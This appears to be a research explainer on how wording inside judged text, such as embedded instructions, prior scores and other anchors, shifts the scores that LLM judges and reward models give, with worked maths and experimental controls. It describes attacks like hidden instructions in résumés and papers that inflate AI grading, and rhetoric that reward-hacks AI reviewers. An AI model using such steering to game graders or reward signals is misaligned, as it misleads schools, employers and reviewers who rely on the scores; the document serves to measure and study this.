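# How text inside the judged input can steer the scores that language models assign

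## How does a language model turn a text into a number?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. A developer gives the model an essay, a research paper or another chatbot's answer, along with instructions for assessing it, and software records the score, label or preference the model returns. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. The model is the judge, and the text it assesses is the judged text. The judge reads its instructions and the judged text in the same prompt, so words in the judged text can steer the score, which means changing it without changing the quality of the work.

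Suppose a student writes 300 words on whether a city should close its centre to cars, and the school wants a mark from 1 to 5. The grading software assembles a prompt that starts with an instruction to act as an experienced rater and mark one essay. The marking criteria come next, usually as a rubric, which is a written list that often describes what earns each mark. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) gives a short rubric for TOEFL11, a collection of essays by learners of English. An essay gets a 5 if it treats the topic fully, with clear organisation and strong examples, and a 4 if it does well but leaves some points unclear. The student's essay follows the criteria, and the prompt ends with a line on the output format, such as one whole number and a sentence of explanation.

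Prompts in current research look much the same. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 22 models mark essays by American pupils. Each model received a one-line role, the official rubric and the essay, and had to return a whole number from 1 to 6 with a short rationale in JSON, a format that other software can read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes judges that also receive a reference answer, which helps when the judge may not know the facts. In systems that revise a text until it passes, the prompt can also include a record of earlier rounds. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) built their experiments around such a record, which gave an attempt number and a previous score.

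The wording of the developer's prompt affects the scores a model gives. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared prompts that only name the scale or the traits with prompts that include a full rubric describing every level. They measured agreement with human raters by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and which penalises each miss by the square of its size. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.60 when the model gave one overall score, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 when the model scored six traits separately.

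### One sequence of tokens

A developer may write a prompt in parts, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used library for running open models, chat software converts a list of messages, each with a role such as system or user, into one token sequence with control tokens that show the structure. The model has learned from examples what tends to follow these control tokens, but no mechanism forces it to treat the words after one as instructions and the words after another as material. In the prompt that Rangel and Davalos used, the rubric and the essay share one user message, so no control token for a role separates them.

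David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A parameterised query guarantees that a database treats a visitor's input as data, whatever it contains. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it only predicts the next token. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a theorem that perfect prevention of injected instructions is impossible if a model maps instructions and data into the same vector space and nothing enforces a separation. The theorem gives no failure rate, so it is consistent with a judge that confuses instructions and data only once in a million essays. Developers can put delimiters around the essay and warn the judge about its contents, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack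 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary.

The essay has to influence the score, but a stray remark inside it affects the score through the same process as the argument does.

### Logits and probabilities

After reading the prompt, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

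P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For the essay on cars, the model might produce logits of 6.00 for "3", 6.92 for "4" and 6.41 for "5" at the position where the mark belongs, with much lower logits for all other tokens. The probabilities are then 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit would not change them.

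Services that expose these probabilities usually report their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs. Exponentiating a logprob gives back the probability. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as it judged a piece of creative writing with no earlier score in the prompt. They got probabilities of 0.926 for the digit "5" and 0.074 for "4", which correspond to logprobs of about −0.08 and −2.60.

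### Reading out the score

Most systems let the model write a score and then extract it from the reply. This is called pointwise scoring when the prompt contains one text and the answer is a number. At temperature 0, the model always writes its most probable token, so the essay on cars gets a 4. At temperature 1, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the same essay would get a 3 in one run out of five.

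*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms that the rubric in a pointwise prompt can take. It can describe every possible score, so that the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, or it can list several criteria and give only a range for each. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) scored papers from 0 to 2 on five criteria, for a total out of 10.

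Extracting the score from the model's reply is fiddly. Rangel and Davalos wrote a parser that first tries to read the whole reply as JSON, then looks for a JSON object inside other text, then for anything labelled as a score, and finally for a lone digit. Wanjura and colleagues used a second language model to extract the number. Kapetanovic and colleagues attempted 192,000 evaluations and obtained a usable score from 185,271. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scores parsed from generated text are sensitive to the details of prompting, decoding and tokenization.

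A written 4 also discards half of the probability in the example. The expected score keeps it, by weighting each possible mark k, from 1 to the maximum K, by its probability:

E = Σₖ k · P(k)

| Mark | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

The products add up to 4.10. The model would also write 4 for a weaker essay with probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, but that essay's expected score would be 3.70. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) use this formula after rescaling the probabilities of the K marks to add up to 1, because the model always gives a little probability to tokens that are not marks.

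The expected score's extra decimals carry information about quality. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that, across several models and tasks, the expected score agreed with the reference preferences more often than the written mark did in 92 of 120 cases. In one test, GPT-4o gave both answers the same written mark on a nine-point scale in 17% of pairs, and the expected score identified the better answer in 72% of those ties. Whether the expected score is also harder to steer is a separate question. Much of its benefit disappears when the judge writes out its reasoning first. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's marks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this drop to the model having settled on one line of reasoning.

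Finer scales make expected scores harder to compute. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) computes them on a scale of 0 to 100, where a probability of 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" gives 34. But *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports a commercial service that returns logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens, so those for at least 81 of the 101 possible scores are missing, though these are normally the improbable ones. Decimal scores are a bigger problem. In one condition of the GPT-4.1 test, practically all the probability at the score position was on "4", but the written scores averaged 4.36, so more digits must have followed, which an expected score computed from the first digit alone would have missed.

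In pairwise comparison the judge sees two texts and says which is better, so the token that matters is a letter such as A or B. Judges tend to favour whichever text stands in a certain position, and the usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped. If F(x, y) is the probability that the judge prefers x when x stands first and y second, Raina and colleagues compute

p = ½ [F(x, y) + 1 − F(y, x)]

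Suppose the judge picks the essay on cars with probability 0.70 when that essay comes first, and picks its rival with probability 0.45 when the rival comes first. The essay on cars then has probability 0.55 in the second order, so p, the average over the two orders, is 0.625. Averaging p over many rivals gives each essay a score, and these scores rank the whole class.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message breaks a rule, *Auditing the Judge* adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides the sum by the total probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens. If the variants of "yes" have a probability of 0.60 and those of "no" have 0.20, the score is 0.75, whereas a written verdict would give only "yes" or "no".

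A reward model scores a text without writing an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it is a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal vector h at the last token of the text into a single number, r = w · h + b. The weights w and the offset b are learned from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, and training pushes the preferred answer's number above the other's. In the standard Bradley-Terry formulation, the probability that answer x is preferred to answer y is 1 / (1 + exp(r_y − r_x)). If x's reward is 1 higher than y's, x therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, while a reward of 0 has no special meaning. There is normally no rubric to inspect. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that a reward model's criteria depend on its training data and that it usually gives no explanation.

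These readings can disagree even when they come from the same model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that Llama-3.1-70B's whole-number scores conflicted with its pairwise choices in 23% of pairs. *JudgeMoE* (2026) therefore treats the method of extracting a score as part of the measurement and asks researchers to report it along with the scale's range.

A 4 from a language model doesn't necessarily mean the same as a 4 from a teacher. In the study by Rangel and Davalos, 97% of the marks from the 18 open-weight models were a 2, 3 or 4 on the six-point scale, against 85% of the human marks. When nearly all marks fall on three values, one extra point is a large gain. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that human raters gave a 6. The best of these models reached an agreement of 0.60 with the human raters. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 on a sample of 50 essays,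 about the level at which two human raters agree.

### Where the scores go

Judges are cheap, which must partly explain why they are so widely used. Rangel and Davalos estimate that marking 150 essays with an open-weight model costs between 2 cents and $1.08 at list prices. Search engineers use judges to label how well a result fits a query, and AI developers use them to filter training data and to supply rewards for training other models. TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* cites a March 2025 study in *Nature* in which about 19% of researchers said they had used a language model for some part of peer review. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew some of their data from a system that labels messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Many pipelines use a cutoff to turn the score into an acceptance or a rejection.

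Some job applicants hide instructions in their résumés for the AI that screens them. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that Duke University and partners analyzed 200,000 résumés submitted to a hiring platform and found such instructions in at least 1% of them.

Text can steer a score through anchoring, suggestion or embedded instructions. In anchoring, a number or an earlier verdict in the prompt pulls the new score towards it. Seven of the eight judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested gave lower scores, on average, when the prompt included a low previous score. Suggestion works through wording that implies quality. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) examines a mild form, in which a model rewrites a paper's abstract to earn a better review while keeping to what the paper supports. An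 embedded instruction is a sentence in the judged text that tells the judge what to do. In roughly 40,000 gradings by Wanjura and colleagues, simple instructions barely changed the scores from most of the leading models but raised those from the small GPT-4o mini by nearly 20 percentage points.

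## How can steering be told apart from noise and from honest evidence?

To find out whether a sentence steers a judge, an experimenter can score one text twice, with the sentence and without it. The work is the same both times, so its quality cannot explain a difference between the scores. This is a paired test. If s(x) is the score of text x, and s(x + w) is its score after the experimenter adds the words w, the shift for that text is

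d = s(x + w) − s(x)

The machine learning conference ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers mark papers down for that statement. The researchers took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and changed only the body of the AI-use section. The new statements ranged from reporting no AI use, through help with grammar or code, to saying that AI wrote the entire paper. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews, two for each version they received. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI wrote the entire paper than when it reported no AI use. Statements about help with writing, code or research made no significant difference.

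The most extreme statement also served as a positive control, a change that any reviewer who reads the section should react to. Without one, a shift of zero could mean either that the judge read the words and gave them no weight or that the software cut them off before they reached the judge.

The clean and altered texts need to be scored by the same model version with the same surrounding prompt. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave up to 24 ICLR submissions to successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Version 4.6, from February 2026, put 82% of them on the accept side, and version 5.5, from September, put 12% there. The share for version 4.6 fell to 57% when a single line replaced the standard system prompt of the software that ran the model. An experimenter who scored the clean texts before such a change and the altered texts after it would wrongly attribute the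 drop to the added words.

### Adding words and replacing text

Adding a sentence leaves the original work intact, so its quality stays fixed. Rewriting is harder to interpret, because a model that polishes a paper may also repair an argument or drop a caveat. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used 504 ICLR papers, had Claude Opus 5 do the rewriting, and compared the results with the originals for meaning, vocabulary and factual consistency. Such checks can catch a changed claim, but they can't settle whether a clearer explanation is a real improvement, as it is when the rubric gives marks for clarity.

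An experimenter can also replace the whole text with something else, such as a stock phrase with no content. The shift in score then combines the change in quality with the judge's error, so it is more useful to compare the new text's score with the score it deserves. Suppose an essay scores 3 out of 5, and the phrase that replaces it scores 4 but deserves 1. The shift is +1, but the judge overrated the phrase by 3 points. A successful replacement is also weak evidence about how the same phrase would affect the score at the end of a real essay, where the judge also has 300 words of argument to weigh.

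### When the added words are true

Suppose the student who wrote about cars in the city centre adds, truthfully, that she won a county essay prize last year. The prize may well predict a good essay, but the school is marking this essay, and the added sentence makes it no better. If the sentence raised her mark, that would be steering, even though it is true. On a job application the same sentence would be legitimate evidence, because the employer is assessing the person. The experimenter therefore has to decide what the score should measure before classifying even a true sentence as steering or evidence.

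Conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers have decided that a famous university should not improve a paper's rating. Leysen and colleagues cite two studies in which language models rated identical manuscripts higher when the authors came from prestigious institutions, but note that not every audit has found this.

An honest statement that AI wrote the whole paper is a harder case. Disclosure policies assume that such a statement will not hurt a sound paper. But a reviewer cannot rerun the experiments from a PDF, and might reasonably trust the results less if no human had checked them. The experiment shows that AI reviewers respond to the statement, but not whether the response would be a mistake across real papers. That depends on whether papers written entirely by AI contain more hidden errors.

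An honest admission of weakness raises a similar problem. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models were 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that the authors had disclosed. Deleting the admission would leave the experiments as weak as before, so a resulting rise in the soundness score would be steering. But a rubric that rewards candour should give the paper a lower mark without the admission.

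A real earlier grade can carry information too. Suppose a teacher gave the essay a 3, the judge alone would give it a 4, and their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The error of their average, 3.5, has a standard deviation of about 0.42, so a judge meant to give the best estimate should move towards the teacher's mark. But if the school wants an independent second opinion, the judge should not use the teacher's mark, because agreement between the two would then no longer confirm anything. A grade that the student reports in the essay is weaker evidence, because a student who got a bad grade could report the same one.

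Kapetanovic and colleagues avoided this difficulty by drawing the earlier scores at random. A random score is unrelated to the quality of the text, so following it does not improve a judge's scoring. However, the prompt presented the score as a genuine earlier evaluation, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier scores can help human raters whose marks are noisy. Their experiment therefore measures how far judges follow an earlier score, but not how often following a genuine one would help.

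### How much a score moves by itself

At any temperature above 0, a judge can give the same text different scores, as with the essay on cars.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured this noise for 12 judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. Each judge rated chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts, rating every answer ten times at temperature 0.7. The share of ratings that matched the judge's most frequent rating for the same answer was 70 to 80% for the steadiest judges and 40 to 50% for the least steady.

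Newer models' scores still vary from run to run. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten runs per paper. The steadiest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. The differences were small, with 91.5% to 100% of papers staying within one point, depending on the model.

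Requiring ten identical scores in a row is a strict standard. A judge that gives its usual score 90% of the time would meet it for only 35% of texts, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. The Auckland percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Girrbach and colleagues, which are based on single ratings.

How much scores vary when the same work is graded repeatedly depends on the model. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded the homework of 23 students five times with each of four OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 gave 65% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5 did so for only 13%, with one student's total varying by 5 points. The paper advises against grading with models that do not support a low temperature, unless the developer adds stability checks and human review.

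Noise of this size can hide the effect an experimenter is looking for. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) had models revise their projects and graded the results again. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, 76% of the score changes in the third round were smaller than the typical difference between two of its gradings of the same work. With GPT-6 Sol as the grader, 29% were smaller than its typical difference.

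### Four measures and a second clean run

The simplest measure of steering is the mean shift, the average of d over all texts. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change, in either direction, when the experimenter adds the words. The share promoted is the share of texts below a cutoff that reach it with the words added. The false-positive rate is the share of texts that should fail but pass. Measuring it requires a standard from outside the judge, such as a human grade, for which texts should fail.

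Noise affects these measures differently. Imagine 100 essays that all deserve a 3, with a pass mark of 4. The judge gives each essay a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.3. In the first run, about 70 essays get a 3 and about 30 get a 4.

The experimenter now adds a sentence that has no effect and scores all the essays again. Of the 70 that failed, 30%, or 21 essays, now get a 4. Someone who tracked only the essays that first failed would conclude that the sentence raised the scores of 30% of them. But of the 30 essays that first passed, 21 now get a 3, so the mean is unchanged.

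This is regression to the mean. Some essays get a low first score by chance, and these tend to score higher when rated again. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o mini rate 11,513 papers three times each from their abstracts alone. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from lasting differences between papers, was 0.417. With that correlation, and if the relation between runs is linear, a paper that scored 2 points below the average in one run would score about 0.83 below it in the next, a rise of almost 1.2 points with no change to the text.

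The control is a second clean run. The experimenter uses the first clean run only to select the texts, then scores them twice more, once unchanged and once with the added words. Suppose a different sentence really does steer the judge, and raises the probability of a 4 from 0.3 to 0.5. On average, the results would be:

| Measure | Second clean run | Run with the steering sentence |
|---|---|---|
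| Mean shift from the first run | 0 | +0.20 |
| Flip rate | 42% | 50% |
| Share promoted | 30% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 50% |

Without the control, the sentence seems to promote half of the failing essays. Its true effect is 20 percentage points, the difference between the columns. The flip rate is especially misleading on its own, because noise accounts for 42 of its 50 points.

Leysen and colleagues also applied this control to highly rated papers. They simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of submissions that one AI reviewer rates highest. Some of these papers score well by chance and tend to score lower when reviewed again. The researchers therefore compared two new reviews of each accepted paper, one with the original statement that no AI was used and one with a statement that an AI agent had done much of the research. For reviewers with a statistically significant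 penalty, the AI-agent statement raised the share of accepted papers that were then rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points compared with the original statement.

Li and colleagues select low-scoring papers in their test of hidden instructions. Among papers that score below 8 out of 10 without the instructions, they count how many score higher with them and how many reach 8. They set the temperature to 0.

 

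At that setting, an unchanged text will usually get the same score again, so a second clean run may reveal nothing. But a score close to the boundary between two marks can change after any small edit. A better control is a neutral sentence of the same length, in the same place as the text being tested. Leysen and colleagues similarly used a sentence reporting no AI use as their baseline, instead of a blank.

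### Few texts or many

An experimenter with a fixed budget can score a few texts many times or many texts a few times. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect from one text to another, and σ the standard deviation of a single score from one run to the next. With n texts and r runs of each version, the standard error of the mean shift is

√(τ²/n + 2σ²/(nr))

Scoring each text more times shrinks only the second term. If τ and σ are both 0.5 points, scoring 20 texts 100 times in each version gives a standard error of 0.11. Scoring 2,000 texts once in each version takes the same number of runs and gives a standard error of 0.02.

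Kapetanovic and colleagues took all their scores from 20 texts. They calculated their uncertainty by resampling the texts, because more replies about the same summary don't show how a judge would treat a different one. With many texts, one run of each can be enough. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) estimated twelve effects of rhetorical changes with GPT-5 mini, first from one review per paper and then from the average of three. The estimates differed by 0.04 rating points on average and by 0.10 at most.

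A model's average score can stay stable while individual scores vary between runs. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam papers four times. The class average stayed between 15.09 and 15.18 out of 40, but only 49% of the students got the same total every time. To learn whether a sentence changed one student's mark, an experimenter has to score that student's paper repeatedly, with and without the sentence.

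## Do numbers and earlier verdicts in the prompt act as anchors?

Psychologists described anchoring in people long before anyone looked for it in language models. In the best-known experiment, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked volunteers to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped on 10 and 45% when it stopped on 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question.

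The anchoring index measures the effect by dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts typical values for people at 0.4 to 0.6. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997 that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, so someone who has just considered an anchor of 65% thinks more readily of reasons for a high answer. Anchors can still influence experts and people who know about the effect.

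The prompt of a language model that grades essays can contain several numbers, such as a score from an earlier round, marks for other essays in the same batch, or a mark the model has just given for a different criterion.

### Early reports in language models

The first tests on language models borrowed the psychologists' designs. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, cites 2023 work in which Gaurav Suri and colleagues compared ChatGPT and GPT-4 with people and found that estimates differed after high and low anchors. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with a high or low hint. The answers were higher with the high hint in 151 of 162 comparisons.

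In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) looked for anchoring by having GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, within a single reply. The model's coherence score was therefore already in the text it was continuing when it wrote the consistency score. The two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

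Some correlation between the scores is legitimate, because a muddled summary is also more likely to get its facts wrong. A judge might also base all four scores on one overall impression, which would produce a high correlation without any anchoring. To test the effect of order, Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence to different places in the list. GPT-3.5's rank correlation with the experts on coherence fell slightly, from 0.400 when coherence came first to 0.368 when it came last.

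A later audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), tried a more direct remedy by scoring each criterion in a separate call. This halved the overlap among the sub-scores. The other half remained even though the judge had no earlier scores to follow, so anchoring can explain at most about half of the overlap in that test.

### An earlier score drawn at random

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the largest experiment on judges. Their 20 texts were five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be "competent but not exceptional", and the researchers replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor.

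Eight judges scored every text from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The prompt in the first condition contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added a notice that the answer was a revision. The third included the revision notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. The researchers kept the prior scores below 4 because they were imitating a system with a pass mark of 4.0, in which only failed texts are revised and judged again. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures.

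The table gives the average difference between the third and first conditions, with 95% intervals that reflect how much the result depends on the choice of texts.

| Judge | Shift in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 |
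| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 |

The largest shifts came from two commercial models, so more capable models were not less affected here. Size did not predict the effect within the Llama family, where the smallest of the three models shifted most and the middle one least. Claude's wide interval means its shift varied a lot from text to text. All eight judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, whose shifts could be larger or smaller.

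The shift also depended on the kind of text. It averaged −0.338 for factual answers, −0.322 for summaries and −0.282 for creative writing, but only −0.047 for code reviews. Code may give a judge firmer grounds for its score, but the experiment did not test this. Temperature made little difference.

Many of the texts scored close to 5 in the clean condition, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and text with a clean average from 3.0 up to 4.5. Fifty of them still shifted downwards, and the mean shift over all 60 was −0.227.

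It is less clear that the prior score itself caused the effect. The third prompt differed from the second in its layout and attempt number as well as the prior score, and no condition put an irrelevant number in the same place. On one piece of creative writing, the revision notice alone lowered GPT-4.1's average from 5.00 to 4.80, and the full block of metadata lowered it to 4.36. The attempt number might also lower the score, because a text on its fourth attempt has presumably failed three times.

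### Earlier labels

An earlier verdict can also be a word. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 messages from a company's compliance system, where human reviewers had given each message one of three labels. The company's original classifier, a small Llama model, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

The researchers first asked GPT-4.1 to label the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. Without any metadata, it corrected 48 of them (21.62%). It corrected 22.97% when the prompt said that this was a re-evaluation, but only 25 messages (11.26%) when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. The notice alone did not lower the correction rate, which makes it more likely that the label caused the drop.

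These were hard cases, since GPT-4.1 chose the classifier's wrong label for 65.77% of them even when the label was not in the prompt. Adding the label to the prompt raised the figure to 81.53%.

For each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these messages correctly without metadata, but it switched to the supplied wrong label on 17 of them, about 10%. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because across all 219 messages, GPT-4.1 chose that wrong label 25 times without metadata and 41 times with it.

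### High scores and bare numbers

Every prior score in the main experiment was low, but someone who wants a good mark would supply a high one. Preiss and Yang (2026) tested the whole range in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*. They asked Llama and Falcon models to review 98 research outputs in the allied health professions, which specialists at a British university had already rated from 1 to 4. They included a guide score in each prompt and tried all four values for every paper.

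The final score matched the guide score in 31.89% of cases, close to the 25% expected from a judge that ignores the guide. If such a judge gives a paper a 3 whatever the prompt contains, its score matches one of the four guide scores. The correlation between the guide score and the final score is more informative, because it would be zero for such a judge. It was 0.32, so these models did follow the guide score, but loosely.

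In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) added a reference answer marked with a 5 to the prompt, which changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. The reference answer adds content as well as a number, so the change is not necessarily due to anchoring. On the same two datasets, listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed between 22% and 46% of the scores, even though it added no information.

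The cleanest test of a bare number used 100 general knowledge questions. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine before each question, with a low or high number as the machine's result. The control version replaced the number with a string of the letter X that had the same number of tokens. The model chose among nine possible answers, and the researchers computed its expected answer from their probabilities. Everything except the number stayed the same, a control that the experiment with prior scores lacked.

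All four models' answers moved towards the anchor, whether it was low or high. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B moved down by 14% of the range of possible answers after a low number and up by 20% after a high one. The corresponding Llama model moved down by 6% and up by 2%. A number can therefore shift an answer in either direction even without an authoritative source, though these were small models answering trivia questions.

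The number was outside the judged text in all of these experiments. Kapetanovic and colleagues put the prior scores in a separate block that looked like a record kept by the grading system. A judge may give less weight to an earlier grade that a student reports in the essay.

Ordinary numbers are probably even weaker anchors. Huang and colleagues found anchoring on 36.7% of questions when they first asked GPT-4o whether the answer was higher or lower than some value, and on 12.8% when the prompt contained an unrelated number. However, they used a different criterion for each type. These results suggest that numbers an essay happens to mention, as in "three out of five residents", would shift its score less than an explicit earlier grade, even if they also appear on the marking scale.

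### How an anchor reaches the answer

To affect the score, an anchor has to change the logits at the position where the judge writes it. For the student's essay on cars, the judge gave probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to the marks 3, 4 and 5. If an earlier mark of 3 in the prompt adds 1 to the logit of "3" and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.37 and 0.22. The written mark drops from 4 to 3, and the expected score falls from 4.10 to 3.82. If the judge had started with probabilities of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03, the same change would have lowered the expected score only from 4.01 to 3.98, and the written mark would have stayed at 4.

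This fits an earlier finding, cited by Owusu and colleagues, that models with low confidence in an answer were susceptible to anchors even when the answer was right, while models that were confidently wrong could resist them. Borderline essays should therefore be the easiest to steer.

Huang and colleagues tried to find where in the network an anchor acts, using activation patching on a Llama model with 32 layers. Each layer of a language model updates an internal vector for every token in the prompt. They ran the model on a question with an anchor, ran it again on a corrupted version of the input, and then repeated the corrupted run while restoring one token's vector at one layer to its value from the first run. If the original answer comes back, the restored vector matters for that answer.

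The tokens of the anchoring hint mattered only before the middle layers, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the effect is shallow. However, the test covered ten questions and measured only where the hint's own tokens matter. The model may have copied their information to other positions by the middle layers.

Owusu and colleagues instead traced the connections between components. The important connections began mostly in earlier layers in Llama and in middle and later layers in Qwen. Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of the most important 5% of connections, and the connections found with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. This is indirect evidence that a judge that follows low scores would also follow high ones.

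Further training can rearrange these pathways. The top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model accounted for 92% of the effect of low anchors. The connections that ranked highest in the instruction-tuned version accounted for only 29%. A correction built for one version of a judge might therefore fail on the next version.

Valencia-Clavijo measured how much the anchor contributes to the output without looking inside the model. The prompts had four parts: a scene, a comparison, a question and the anchor. For each answer y from 0% to 100%, the anchor's contribution is the average change in log-probability when the anchor joins each of the eight possible combinations S of the other three parts:

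β(y) = ⅛ Σ_S [log P(y | S with anchor) − log P(y | S)]

In six small, older models, anchors of 10 and 65 produced expected answers a median of 7 percentage points apart, compared with 20 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But in one of the models, GPT-Neo-125M, the expected answer often rose with the anchor while the average Banzhaf value, which measures an input's effect averaged over all combinations of the other inputs, fell.

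This mismatch can occur because the average covers all 101 answers. It reflects whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, so it can stay the same when probability moves from low percentages to high ones. Valencia-Clavijo does not present the values as an explanation of the internal mechanism.

### When following an earlier score is reasonable

A judge meant to give the best estimate should move towards an independent earlier score, as with the teacher's mark of 3. The ideal weight for that score depends on how accurate each rater is:

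w = σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_E²)

where σ_J is the judge's typical error and σ_E is the earlier rater's.

GPT-4.1 behaved much like this on one of the summaries that Kapetanovic and colleagues studied. Its scores averaged 4.25 without metadata and 3.82 across prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Each extra point in the prior score raised its own score by about 0.27. A judge that gave the prior score a weight of 0.27 would have averaged 3.77, close to the observed 3.82. That weight would be right if the earlier rater's typical error were about 1.7 times the judge's own.

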